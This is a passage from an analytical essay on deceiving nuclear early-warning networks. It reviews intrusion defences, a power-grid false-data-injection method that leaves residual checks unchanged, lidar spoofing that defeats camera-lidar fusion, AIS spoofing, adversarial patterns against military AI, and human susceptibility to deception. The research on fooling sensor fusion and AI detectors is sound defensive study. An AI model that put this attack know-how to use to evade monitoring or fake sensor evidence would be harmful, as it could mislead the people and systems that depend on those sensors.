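A warning network is much harder to enter than an ordinary office network. Lindsay thinks the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and controlling it secretly "cannot be overstated". The defences he lists include limited connections, network monitoring, redundant links and varied equipment.

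Isolation keeps most intruders out, but a warning network cannot be completely sealed because it has to receive data from sensors around the world and send warnings to other commands. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that it also depends on outside parts and services, and on people who could introduce malicious code by accident or on purpose.

Encryption protects messages travelling between sites, but it is a poor defence against an intruder who controls a common node. The node usually has to decrypt data before it can compare them. If the intruder alters the data at that stage, the system will encrypt the false result and send it on with the same marks of authenticity as a real warning.

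Old equipment can be difficult to attack because few outsiders understand it and it may lack the connections of newer systems, but it is also harder to maintain. Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade took five to seven years, and that the equipment was usually obsolete before it entered service. One communications device at NORAD was 20 years old. Age seems a weak form of security if it also makes false alarms more common, because staff who often see malfunctions may mistake an intrusion for another malfunction.

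Separate chains from the sensors to several command posts are probably the best of these defences, because they force an intruder to succeed in more than one place. But separation is expensive, and military planners have often preferred common equipment. In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed NORAD to use the standard computers of a worldwide command network. GAO objected because the computers could not meet NORAD's needs. Lindsay raises a different problem, that standard equipment may have the same weakness everywhere. Varied equipment avoids this but is harder to connect, and each connection can introduce errors.

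Modernisation can bring stronger authentication and better monitoring, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that digital upgrades can also introduce new vulnerabilities. According to Hayes, the upgraded American radars now provide tracks for missile defence and space surveillance as well as warning. Sharing this data allows more people to notice an error, but it also requires more connections, and a false track could reach several kinds of user at once.

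When Lindsay wrote in 2019, an intrusion of this kind still depended on scarce human specialists. By 2026, AI systems could do much of the technical work of breaking into ordinary computer networks, so a shortage of specialists protects a warning network less than it did. There seems to be no public evidence that an AI system has entered a nuclear warning network or been tested against a realistic copy of one.

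Successful intrusions into ordinary networks are an uncertain guide to the risk for warning networks, because ordinary networks are usually easier to reach and run software that outsiders can study. An intruder in a warning network would also have to learn how the command posts check one another, without making mistakes that alert the staff. AI could help analyse the data the intruder had collected, but the intruder would still need to reach separate sensor chains. AI's effect on the danger therefore depends partly on whether governments keep those chains separate as they modernise their warning systems.

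## How have fixed checks and learned fusion fared when researchers attacked them?

Researchers cannot test attacks on a nuclear warning network, so the experimental evidence comes from power grids, cars, ships and military imagery. In these systems, comparing sensors with one another stops most careless deceptions but works much less well against an attacker who knows what the system compares.

### False data that fit

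An intruder who can alter several sensors' reports still has to make them agree. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that simple algebra can be enough to do this in a power grid.

A power grid's control centre uses meter readings, z, to calculate an estimate, x, of the grid's condition. A table of numbers, H, describes how each meter should respond to each part of that condition, so Hx is the set of readings the centre would expect if its estimate were right. The centre chooses the x that best fits the readings, and concludes that some readings are bad if the gap between actual and expected readings, z − Hx, is larger than a set threshold.

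An attacker can choose any false change to the estimate, c, and add to the meters exactly the readings that such a change would have produced. The added data are then a = Hc. The centre's estimate moves from x to x + c, and the new gap is:

(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx

This is the same gap as before, so the false data pass whenever the honest data would have passed. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it would reject the honest readings just as often. The attacker can also make c as large as they like without changing the gap. To detect the false data, the centre would need something the attacker could not anticipate, such as a protected meter or a random test signal.

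Liu and colleagues tested the attack in simulations of standard grids. The largest had 1,122 meters, and an attacker usually had to alter only ten of them to change one chosen quantity to a chosen value. This is presumably because most meters do not respond to that quantity.

The attacker must know H, which depends on the layout of the grid and is not easy to obtain, and must alter the readings before the centre uses them. The simulations also used a simplified, linear model of power flow. But the result overturned the common assumption that bad readings would change the gap. Engineers already had methods for dealing with several related bad readings, which could make an accurate meter look like the worst one. All those methods relied on the gap to detect a problem, so they missed an attack that left it unchanged.

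A simple example with three sensors shows the difference between detecting that some readings are false and identifying which ones. Suppose all three sensors measure the same quantity, whose true value is about 10, and an attacker adds 5 to some of the readings.

| Sensors altered | Readings | Median | Largest disagreement | What the check suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 | All is well |
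| One | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | The first sensor is wrong |
| Two | 15.1, 14.9, 10.0 | 14.9 | 5.1 | The third sensor is wrong |
| Three | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.2 | All is well |

With one false reading, the check raises an alarm and the median is still correct. With two, the check still raises an alarm, but the median moves to 14.9 and the only correct sensor appears to be the faulty one. An operator who disconnected that sensor would remove the only correct reading. With three, the sensors disagree exactly as much as they did before the attack. This third case is a small example of the grid result, with c equal to 5 and every entry in H equal to 1.

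### How many sensors can lie?

Secure state estimation is the study of how to recover a system's true state when an attacker controls some of its sensors. *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (2019) gives the field's general limit in its simplest form: correct estimation is impossible once an attacker has corrupted half or more of the sensors. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) proves that, if the system meets certain conditions, its method can correct for any number of corrupted sensors below half, which means up to one out of three or three out of seven.

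The limit exists for the same reason as in the toy case. When two readings agree and a third differs, no calculation can determine, without further information, whether the pair or the third is false.

A system with only two sensors cannot correct a false reading from either one. A corroboration rule such as dual phenomenology can reveal that infrared and radar conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Someone has to settle that with other evidence, such as data from a second satellite, a call to the radar site or knowledge of a test.

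*Linear system security* (2017) describes the limit with a "security index", the smallest number of sensors an attacker must alter to avoid detection. Once the attacker controls at least half that number, the system may detect the attack but be unable to correct it. In one of the paper's examples, a system with seven sensors has an index of five, so an attacker needs three sensors to prevent correction and five to avoid detection. The toy system's index is three, because all its sensors measure the same thing.

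The grid's index is far lower than its number of meters. In most simulated cases, altering ten meters, less than 1 per cent of the total, was enough. So the limit of one half applies to sensors that fully duplicate one another. When each sensor measures only part of the situation, an attacker needs to control only the sensors whose readings could expose a particular deception.

Nakahira and Mo proved a general version for noisy systems in *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018). When an attacker may control any ρ sensors, the system can keep its errors within bounds only if it could still track what is happening after losing any 2ρ of them. The factor of two arises because the readings from ρ compromised sensors can fit a false account while those from ρ sound sensors fit the true one, so the system needs the remaining sensors to tell which account is true.

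A more recent paper, *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), claims to recover the exact state "under proper conditions" even when an attacker controls more than half the sensors. Knowing how a system changes over time can supply information that one set of readings lacks, so the limit may be less strict than the simple version suggests. But if the toy system had only its three numbers, no method could reliably recover the true value when two of them were false and matched.

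### Cars that combine cameras and lasers

Self-driving cars provide the closest experimental parallel to a two-sensor rule, because many combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, in a study led from Duke University, tested what happens when an attacker deceives only the lidar (*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021). Newer driving software may behave differently.

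The attacker in the study had no access to the car's software and could not touch the camera. In the simplest attack, the researchers added a false object to the lidar data without considering what the camera would see. Three of the four fusion programs they tested this way generally accepted the false object less than 5 per cent of the time, and some less than 1 per cent. The fourth did worse, but nearly 40 per cent of the objects it reported were false even when nobody was attacking it.

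The researchers then placed the false object directly in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. A single camera shows an object's direction but cannot measure its distance, so the software treated the image of a real car in the right direction as support for a lidar report that put a car at the wrong distance. The attacker needed to know only roughly where the real car was.

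All eight programs in the study were vulnerable to this attack, including the five that combined camera and lidar. For almost every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, the attacker had at least one way to create a false object. The attack could also make all but one of the programs in the main test miss about half of the real cars at 35 metres. Existing defences failed because they looked for inconsistencies that the attack avoided.

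The researchers tried many combinations of settings, and "nearly 100 per cent" is the share of cars for which at least one worked, not the chance that a single attempt would succeed. Most of the roughly 75 million trials added simulated false points to recorded street scenes. A physical test showed that a laser could place false points behind a real car and move them steadily nearer or farther away, but the researchers had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the attacker and the target car moving.

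Even so, the experiment reveals a weakness that counting the sensors would miss. The attacker never touched the camera, and it worked perfectly. Its data still supported the false distance because the camera could not measure distance. In the notation of the grid example, the camera's row in H had a zero for distance.

For a warning system, this suggests asking which features of an attack only one kind of sensor can measure. One such feature is the number of approaching objects, so decoys could inflate the apparent size of an attack that both sensors had correctly confirmed.

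### Data fusion as a defence at sea

Attackers already deceive ships' receivers. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measures large-scale spoofing of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, in global shipping. Ships also broadcast their identity, position and size over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has little protection against false messages.

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tried to use data fusion as a defence. Their system for uncrewed vessels combines AIS, radar and a camera, with a separate AI model looking for ships in each kind of data. The system then checks whether the other sensors also show the ship, whether the positions match, and whether the ship's stated size fits its radar echo. Passing a check raises the system's confidence in the ship by a fixed amount,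 and failing lowers it. The system shows the result to a remote operator and does not block suspicious ships automatically.

The researchers added the size check after fooling a basic version of the system with false AIS messages that reported a ship near a small real object, such as a buoy. The buoy appeared on the radar and the camera, so all three sources seemed to agree. Comparing sizes makes this harder, because a buoy's echo is too small for the oil tanker that the AIS message describes.

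For the main tests, the researchers used data from a vessel operating off Plymouth, England. They measured how far the system's confidence was from the truth. For a ship that does not exist, the correct confidence is 0, so the average error in the table is also the system's average confidence in a false ship.

| Attack | Average confidence without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern that fools only the camera's AI model | 0.50 | 0.00 |
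| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Three false AIS or radar contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five false AIS or radar contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Altered pixels that create false AIS and radar contacts | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The checks worked perfectly against an attack on the camera alone, even though the attacker fully knew the camera's AI model. The system rejected the false ships because radar and AIS showed nothing there, and a two-sensor rule should catch this kind of error. Retraining the camera's model on examples of the attack helped much less and left an average confidence of 0.43.

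The paper's headline claim of up to a 100 per cent improvement against spoofing applies only when there is a single false contact. With three or five, the system performed far worse and remained fairly confident in ships that did not exist. A likely reason is that several false contacts can seem to confirm one another, whereas a lone one has nothing to match. The system did perform better with five than with three, which fits Walter and colleagues' argument that more false contacts give it more information to check.

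The pixel attack exposes a different problem, because the system puts AIS, radar and camera data into one image before all three AI models examine it. The attacker altered that image, which affected evidence from more than one source and made the cross-checks much less useful. Compressing the image did better than the cross-checks in this test, reducing average confidence to 0.33, although the researchers warn that compression can also erase small or distant vessels.

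The study also assumes that radar is very difficult to spoof. That may be reasonable for most criminals at sea, but it would be a poor assumption for a state with experience in electronic warfare. The results show what fusion can do when at least one sensor has not been deceived, but they offer little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who could produce a radar echo of the right size in the right place.

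### How practical are attacks on military AI?

Attacks often work better in the laboratory than in the field. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined this gap for the RAND Corporation in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined an American force that uses AI to search for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, while the enemy tries to hide it.

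Some of their results favoured the attacker. A simple image-recognition model identified 73 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model could reduce this to 8 per cent. An attacker who guessed the model's design wrongly and gathered separate training images could still reduce it to 18 per cent, so keeping the model secret helped only a little. The researchers caution that the model was small and the images simple.

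Physical attacks were much harder. The researchers designed coloured patterns to confuse AI models that detect vehicles in aerial images. When they added the patterns digitally, the models' detection rates fell almost to zero. They then printed the patterns, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns disrupted the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. To work from the much greater distances of military surveillance, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field.

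Zhang and colleagues add that even a pattern that worked 99 per cent of the time would let the AI identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video. That figure assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that fools the AI in one will probably fool it in the next, and the vehicle might stay hidden for longer.

Crude attacks often did as well as sophisticated ones. Small metal reflectors on vehicles reduced the radar model's score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 per cent. For voice recordings, a sophisticated attack reduced correct identification of the speaker from 82 to 70 per cent, while slightly lowering the sound quality reduced it to 32 per cent.

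Overall, RAND judged that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI posed less risk than academic research implied, and that combining different kinds of sensor would reduce the risk further. For example, a pattern printed to fool a camera has no effect on a radar. But the researchers did not think a simple majority vote among sensors would be reliable enough.

Zhang and colleagues use the example of an accident in which nobody was trying to deceive the sensors. In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and a camera, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's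 path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep a continuous record of each object even when sensors disagree about what it is.

This research is reassuring about attempts to hide things but covers little of what matters for faking a missile attack. The researchers chose not to study decoys, which make an AI system see something that isn't there, or intrusions that feed false data directly to the AI. Their experiments did include digital attacks, to represent the best case for an attacker, and these were very effective. The main obstacle they found was getting a false signal through a real sensor, which an intruder inside the network doesn't have to do.

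RAND's advice to respond quickly is also hard to apply to nuclear warning. The report notes that a defender can often retrain an AI system once someone discovers an attack, so that the same trick works only once. RAND says the software update takes hours and training people takes weeks. A false missile attack would be over in half an hour, before either was finished.

### Does learned fusion help or hurt?

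Learned fusion seems to help against noise, broken sensors and attackers who don't try to make their false data consistent across sensors. In the car experiment, for example, most programs that used two sensors rejected the simple attack. But the same programs failed when the attacker made the false object consistent with what the camera could see, because the combined data then looked like the normal combinations the programs had learned in training.

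A fixed rule would not necessarily have done better, because the improved attack would also have satisfied a rule that required only that both sensors report a car in the same direction. In the maritime system, fixed cross-checks around the AI models stopped some attacks that retraining one model did not, but several false contacts were still treated as trustworthy. Neither experiment was designed to compare a fixed rule with learned fusion against the same attacker, so the evidence doesn't show that either is generally safer. How much information the system compares, and whether the attacker can control all of it, seem to matter more.

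Learned fusion has another disadvantage, which Richter and Tom describe in their study of Chinese missile warning. A corroboration rule works only if people can tell which sensor produced which evidence, and a program that merges the evidence into one verdict can hide that. An officer might see high confidence in an attack without knowing that it came almost entirely from the satellites.

Suppose, for example, that a program scores infrared and radar evidence from 0 to 1, gives infrared 70 per cent of the weight, and reports an attack when the combined score reaches 0.6.

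| Infrared score | Radar score | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | Attack |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.63 | Attack |

The verdicts are identical, but in the second case the radar has found no sign of an attack, so a two-sensor rule would not confirm one. Real learned fusion is more complicated than a weighted average, and its designers could train it to treat the lack of a radar detection as a reason to doubt the alarm. They might not want to, because fusion is often used partly to keep a system working when a sensor fails. A system designed to work without one sensor may also confirm an attack that the sensor has not detected.

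Richter and Tom point to several Chinese studies of this kind of fusion. One, by people associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, aimed to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Two others, from 2017 and 2018, used AI-assisted models to combine data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into a single output. Some Chinese analysts also believe AI could help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

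Other research mentioned in the article focuses on false alarms in individual sensors. For example, specialists at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites. This work could make accidental false alarms rarer, but its value against deliberate deception is less certain, because a filter that removes natural sources of error may accept a signal designed to resemble a missile.

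A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, unlike American military analysts. A designer with that concern would want a system that reports an attack even when some evidence is missing. But the analysis is eight years old and covers AI writing in general, so it is weak evidence about how China has set up its missile warning.

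Fusion and separate confirmation can also coexist. Richter and Tom accept this and describe signs that would suggest China has kept some form of dual phenomenology. Officers might treat the fused result only as advice and still check each kind of sensor before reporting to the leadership, or separate programs might assess the infrared and radar data independently. Richter and Tom found few such signs in Chinese publications. Their argument is persuasive as a warning about design, but the studies they cite show what researchers have proposed, which may differ from what the military has installed.

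An intruder at a common node could still send matching evidence to separate programs, but keeping the programs separate would preserve any disagreement, which a single fused score can erase.

### What does not transfer to missile warning

The algebra of consistent false data applies to any system that checks reports only for consistency with each other. But the success rates in these experiments do not transfer to warning systems, partly because the attackers had advantages that someone trying to deceive such a system would lack.

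The researchers could practise their attacks. Those in the car study tried millions of combinations on recorded scenes and counted a target as vulnerable if any of them worked. The maritime researchers used a program that adjusted the pixels over as many as 500 rounds, guided by the AI's confidence scores. Someone trying to deceive a warning network would get no such feedback. An attacker who had stolen the software could practise on a copy, but would not know whether the copy matched the system in use.

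The attackers also knew how the sensors' readings should relate to one another. In a power grid, that relationship depends on a fixed layout, which an attacker might obtain. In missile warning, it depends partly on the physics of flight and partly on secret details of how each sensor processes its data and what errors it normally makes. False reports that matched too closely might look suspicious, because real sensors never agree perfectly.

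A laser aimed at a car from a few dozen metres away is also a poor guide to what someone could do to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. The car's lidar and camera sit on the same vehicle, whereas warning satellites are in orbit, radars may be on different continents, and their data may arrive through different stations. According to the Nautilus Institute, American theatre units can receive some satellite data directly and process them locally, which could provide another way to check the central system's assessment against raw data.

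Some differences between warning systems and power grids or cars favour the deceiver. A grid has hundreds of meters and a car can check an object many times a second, while a warning system has a few kinds of sensor and may have only minutes. Grids and cars also operate in normal conditions every day, so their designers have plenty of real data to compare with an attack. No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so warning-system engineers train and test their systems on single launches, exercises and simulations. A deceiver may be imitating those same simulations.

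The biggest difference between a self-driving car and a nuclear warning system is that the car may brake for a false object before anyone can intervene, whereas an American president can doubt a warning even when every sensor agrees.

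## Are people harder to deceive than a fixed rule?

People resist a false warning best when it conflicts with what they know or expect. A deceiver who knows what people expect can make the warning match, and they may then believe it more readily than the evidence justifies. Human judgment is therefore likely to protect a warning system better in peacetime, when few people expect an attack, than in a crisis.

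### What people can add

A corroboration rule uses only the inputs its designers chose. If infrared and radar agree, the rule gives the same result on a quiet weekend as during a war. A person can also consider whether the two countries are on bad terms, whether anyone announced a test, and whether an enemy would plausibly attack in this way. People used such knowledge to identify the false reports that came from equipment tests in March 1980.

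People can also doubt a report that meets every condition. In November 1979, officers checked the sensor data even though the false attack on their displays looked realistic. A suspicious officer might notice that two reports match too closely, or that a war would suit a third country at that moment. A fixed rule counts a perfect match as the best evidence unless its designers included an exception.

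Designers can write some context into a rule, for example by making it ignore launches that another country has announced. But they can include only circumstances they have thought of, and an adversary who learns of an exception can use it, perhaps by disguising the start of an attack as an announced test.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case for human judgment is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker that received reports from the Soviet warning satellites. The satellite system, which had entered service only the year before, reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Nobody in the bunker knew that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm.

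Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes Petrov's explanation for treating the alarm as false: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". His superiors had told him repeatedly that the United States would begin with a massive strike meant to overwhelm Soviet forces. In later interviews he gave other reasons, including his distrust of the new system and the lack of confirmation from ground radars. He also said he had not been certain and had put the odds at about even.

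Forden writes that Petrov then refused to pass the alert to his superiors, but others describe him telephoning them to report a false alarm. If he telephoned them, he was advising superiors who could have disagreed with him, rather than keeping the satellite alert from the leadership himself.

It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a war. Forden suggests that the Soviet command may not have wanted to start one on the evidence of a new and unusual system. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, Petrov could not have caused a launch just by reporting that the attack was real. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no decision to use nuclear weapons could have rested on a single warning system. The mission had an interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, but its statement fits Podvig's account. Even if Petrov did not prevent a war, he probably prevented a dangerous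 escalation of the alarm, which was still an important achievement.

The alarm was a malfunction caused by sunlight, so it can show only a limited amount about deception. An adversary who knew what Petrov's superiors had told him to expect would have tried to show him hundreds of missiles, and Forden thinks that hundreds of false launches might have led the Soviet Union to launch by mistake. Petrov would still have had his doubts about the system, and the radars would still have detected nothing, but he could no longer have cited the small number of missiles, the reason he stressed most.

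That reason was itself a simple rule, that a warning of a small attack is a false alarm. It gave the right answer in 1983, but a country that relied on it could dismiss a real attack that began with a single missile. The Norwegian rocket looked like the start of such an attack in 1995.

### What the record of surprise attacks shows

The case against human judgment comes mainly from military history. The 1980 study for the CIA that listed ten maxims of deception used battle data collected by Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, to compare how often attackers achieved surprise under different conditions.

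| Condition | Cases | Cases in which surprise followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker used deception | 138 | 129 | 93% |
| The attacker did not | 86 | 27 | 31% |
| False alerts came first | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| No false alerts came first | 198 | 132 | 67% |

Attackers who used deception achieved surprise about three times as often as those who did not. The commanders they deceived had staffs, scouts and often weeks to think, so there is little reason to expect a warning officer with a few minutes to be harder to deceive.

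Surprise was about as common after false alerts as after deception of any kind. So although the figures on false alerts seem to support the idea that repeated alarms make people ignore a real one, wider deception campaigns as a whole could explain the result if most of the alerts belonged to them. In that case, the figures would not show that the alerts themselves made surprise more likely.

The sample has other weaknesses. Historians are more likely to notice a deception that worked, because a failed one may leave little trace. Attackers who planned a deception may also have prepared more carefully in other ways, which would have helped them achieve surprise even without the deception. And most of the battles were between armies whose sensors were far poorer than those of a modern warning network.

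The main limitation of the data is that they measure how often people failed to foresee an attack, not how often a deceiver provoked people into responding to an attack that was not happening. They are therefore good evidence that people are vulnerable to someone hiding an attack, but almost no evidence about how people would respond to someone faking one.

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, reports another of Whaley's findings on both kinds of error. In ten cases, detailed plans for an attack had reached the enemy beforehand. Five sets were fake and five were genuine. The enemy accepted all five fakes and rejected four of the genuine plans, so it judged correctly only once, where tossing a coin would have been right about five times. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and historians may have remembered them because they were ironic. But excessive trust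 or suspicion alone would not explain why the commanders believed the fakes and doubted most of the genuine plans. They might have made both errors because the deceivers understood what they expected.

### Magruder's principle

The first of the ten maxims, Magruder's principle, describes this pattern. It holds that a deceiver usually does better to strengthen a belief the target already has than to try to change it. In 1944, for instance, Germany gave its coming offensive in the Ardennes a code name that meant "Watch on the Rhine", which suggested the defensive operation the Allies expected.

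Heuer explains the principle with findings from psychology. People tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is unclear. They form impressions quickly but are slow to give them up, treating evidence that fits as support and explaining away the rest. He gives an extreme example from the Second World War, when British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it secretly controlled so that the Germans would trust its other double agents more. The Germans refused to believe that the man had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

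In Whaley's earlier study of 68 strategic surprises and deceptions between 1914 and 1968, deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Deceivers therefore favoured this method, but measuring how much better it worked would require separate success rates for deceptions that confirmed a belief and deceptions that challenged one.

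Expectations can also change slowly without anyone noticing. In February 1942, three large German warships escaped home to Germany from the French port of Brest through the English Channel, within range of British coastal radars. The Germans had been jamming those radars, lightly at first and then a little more each day. British operators attributed the interference to atmospheric conditions and got used to it, so they did not take the heavy jamming on the day of the escape as a warning.

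A fixed rule might have done better than the operators. A rule that compared each day's interference with a preset level would have raised an alarm once the jamming passed that level, however gradually the Germans had increased it. But a rule that adjusted to recent conditions, as many automatic detectors do to cope with changing noise, could have adapted to the jamming just as the operators did.

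Brest is another case of hiding something, and Magruder's principle has different implications for faking an attack. Most people don't expect an attack in peacetime, so the deceiver has to change their minds. In a severe crisis, leaders may already expect the enemy to strike, and a faked attack would confirm that expectation. The false alarm at Moorestown in October 1962 happened during such a crisis.

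Heuer discusses Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In each, officials discounted specific signs of a coming attack because the signs conflicted with a long-held belief about what the enemy would do. Ben-Zvi argued that when the signs matched their beliefs, officials saw a threat and prepared for it. He recommended giving more weight to the specific signs. Heuer agrees that people often give them too little, but notes that Ben-Zvi did not study cases in which officials were right to dismiss alarming signs, and that his advice would produce more false alarms.

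### Which way do watch officers lean?

Warning staff differ from most commanders because their whole job is to look for an attack. Heuer expects them to overestimate its likelihood because they have trained to recognise its signs and rehearsed it many times, so it comes easily to mind. He therefore considers them extremely difficult to persuade that nothing is happening, though an enemy could still wear down their trust with repeated false alarms.

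In War on the Rocks, Nuño and Standley describe the opposite tendency. They say many American operators don't believe in a surprise nuclear attack and look for harmless explanations. Planners script the big exercises months ahead, and the scenarios usually start with a slow build-up of political tension. Many crews treat even no-notice drills as an obligation of the job. Nuño and Standley expect that in a real surprise attack, operators would lose time asking "is this for real?"

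At Pearl Harbor, people missed an attack because they used their knowledge of context to dismiss a correct radar detection. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates using a radar mostly for practice detected at least 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One of them tested the equipment and found no fault. When they reported the contact, headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers.

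Nuño had served on aircraft used for nuclear command and control, so he knew the operators' working conditions, while Heuer reasoned from general psychology. But their accounts may apply at different times. Staff who have spent years watching routine launches probably expect the next one to be routine. If relations with a rival collapse and commanders tell staff to expect an attack, the training that Heuer describes may matter more.

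Heuer doubts that telling staff to watch for deception would help much, because a general suspicion makes people distrust all their evidence and rely more on what they already believed. If the deceiver has set out to confirm those beliefs, people will then tend to dismiss the true evidence that contradicts them. Heuer compares this to the way a magician uses an audience's alertness to direct its attention.

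Heuer also writes that people tend to have more confidence in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount that contains some contradictions. A leader might therefore find two matching sensor reports more convincing than six reports of which five agree, even if the six provide better evidence. Most of these findings come from laboratory experiments, often on tasks very unlike missile warning, and Heuer acknowledges that it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake.

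### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A person who reviews an automated warning can protect against its errors only by sometimes disagreeing with it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, can lead people to act on a false alert, or to do nothing because the system has raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good automated advice.

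Both automated systems and human judgment have contributed to military accidents. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence systems were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an organisation that usually left the automatic settings on. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that answer with their own mistaken judgment that it was a threat.

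Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its training and testing, and whether it was right.

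Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more aware of its limits.

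These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how readily people changed their answers on advice, not how often the advice misled them. Participants got only slightly more than half of the practice rounds right, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice.

Lauren Kahn and her colleagues later ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the comparison group. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was fully trained and tested as when it was not, while the comparison group switched about equally often in both cases. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves,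 the comparison group followed wrong advice from an AI in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets were less prone to this error.

The researchers suggest that military education may help, which is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the comparison group's 52 per cent, and people more confident in their own answers have less reason to change them. The comparison group also came from several countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

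Neither experiment included a deceiver. The errors in the advice were random, and participants could often check the advice against a picture. Warning officers usually cannot see the missile, and a skilled deceiver would make the false report agree with whatever they could check. The cadets' results are therefore encouraging about ordinary machine errors but are much weaker evidence about how people would handle a deliberate fake.

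Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If engineers remove nearly all of a warning system's accidental errors, staff may therefore have little practice at doubting its reports. Frequent false alarms may keep staff suspicious of the system, but may also lead them to ignore it.

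### How people behave in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders, unlike watch officers, have to decide how to respond to a warning. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied such decisions in a wargame with 580 players. Schneider told The Record that she usually puts players in groups of four to six, gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister, and has them discuss a crisis as a cabinet would. In this game, the researchers varied whether a team knew that its own NC3 was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and whether it had a way to attack the other side's.

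They found that fear of being hacked gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. This is some evidence against the idea that leaders who distrust their own network will rush to fire while they can. Teams that had a way into the enemy's network posed the greater danger, because overconfidence in that access encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams whose own networks were vulnerable were also somewhat inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

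That last finding suggests that leaders might respond to the threat of hacking by removing some of the human judgment that could detect a false warning. Governments might also do so to make their nuclear threats more credible. In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments, British members of parliament and the British public sometimes found nuclear threats more credible when a machine would carry them out, although the evidence was inconsistent.

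The wargame tested how players responded to knowing that they might be hacked, not whether they would believe a convincing false attack. Players who know that a network is vulnerable have a reason to doubt it, but a real victim might have no such warning.

For a virtual-reality study, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt worked with Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security to develop a simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit. The participant plays the US president and learns that warning systems have detected nuclear missiles heading for the United States. According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Kütt works, the participant has 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory options would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

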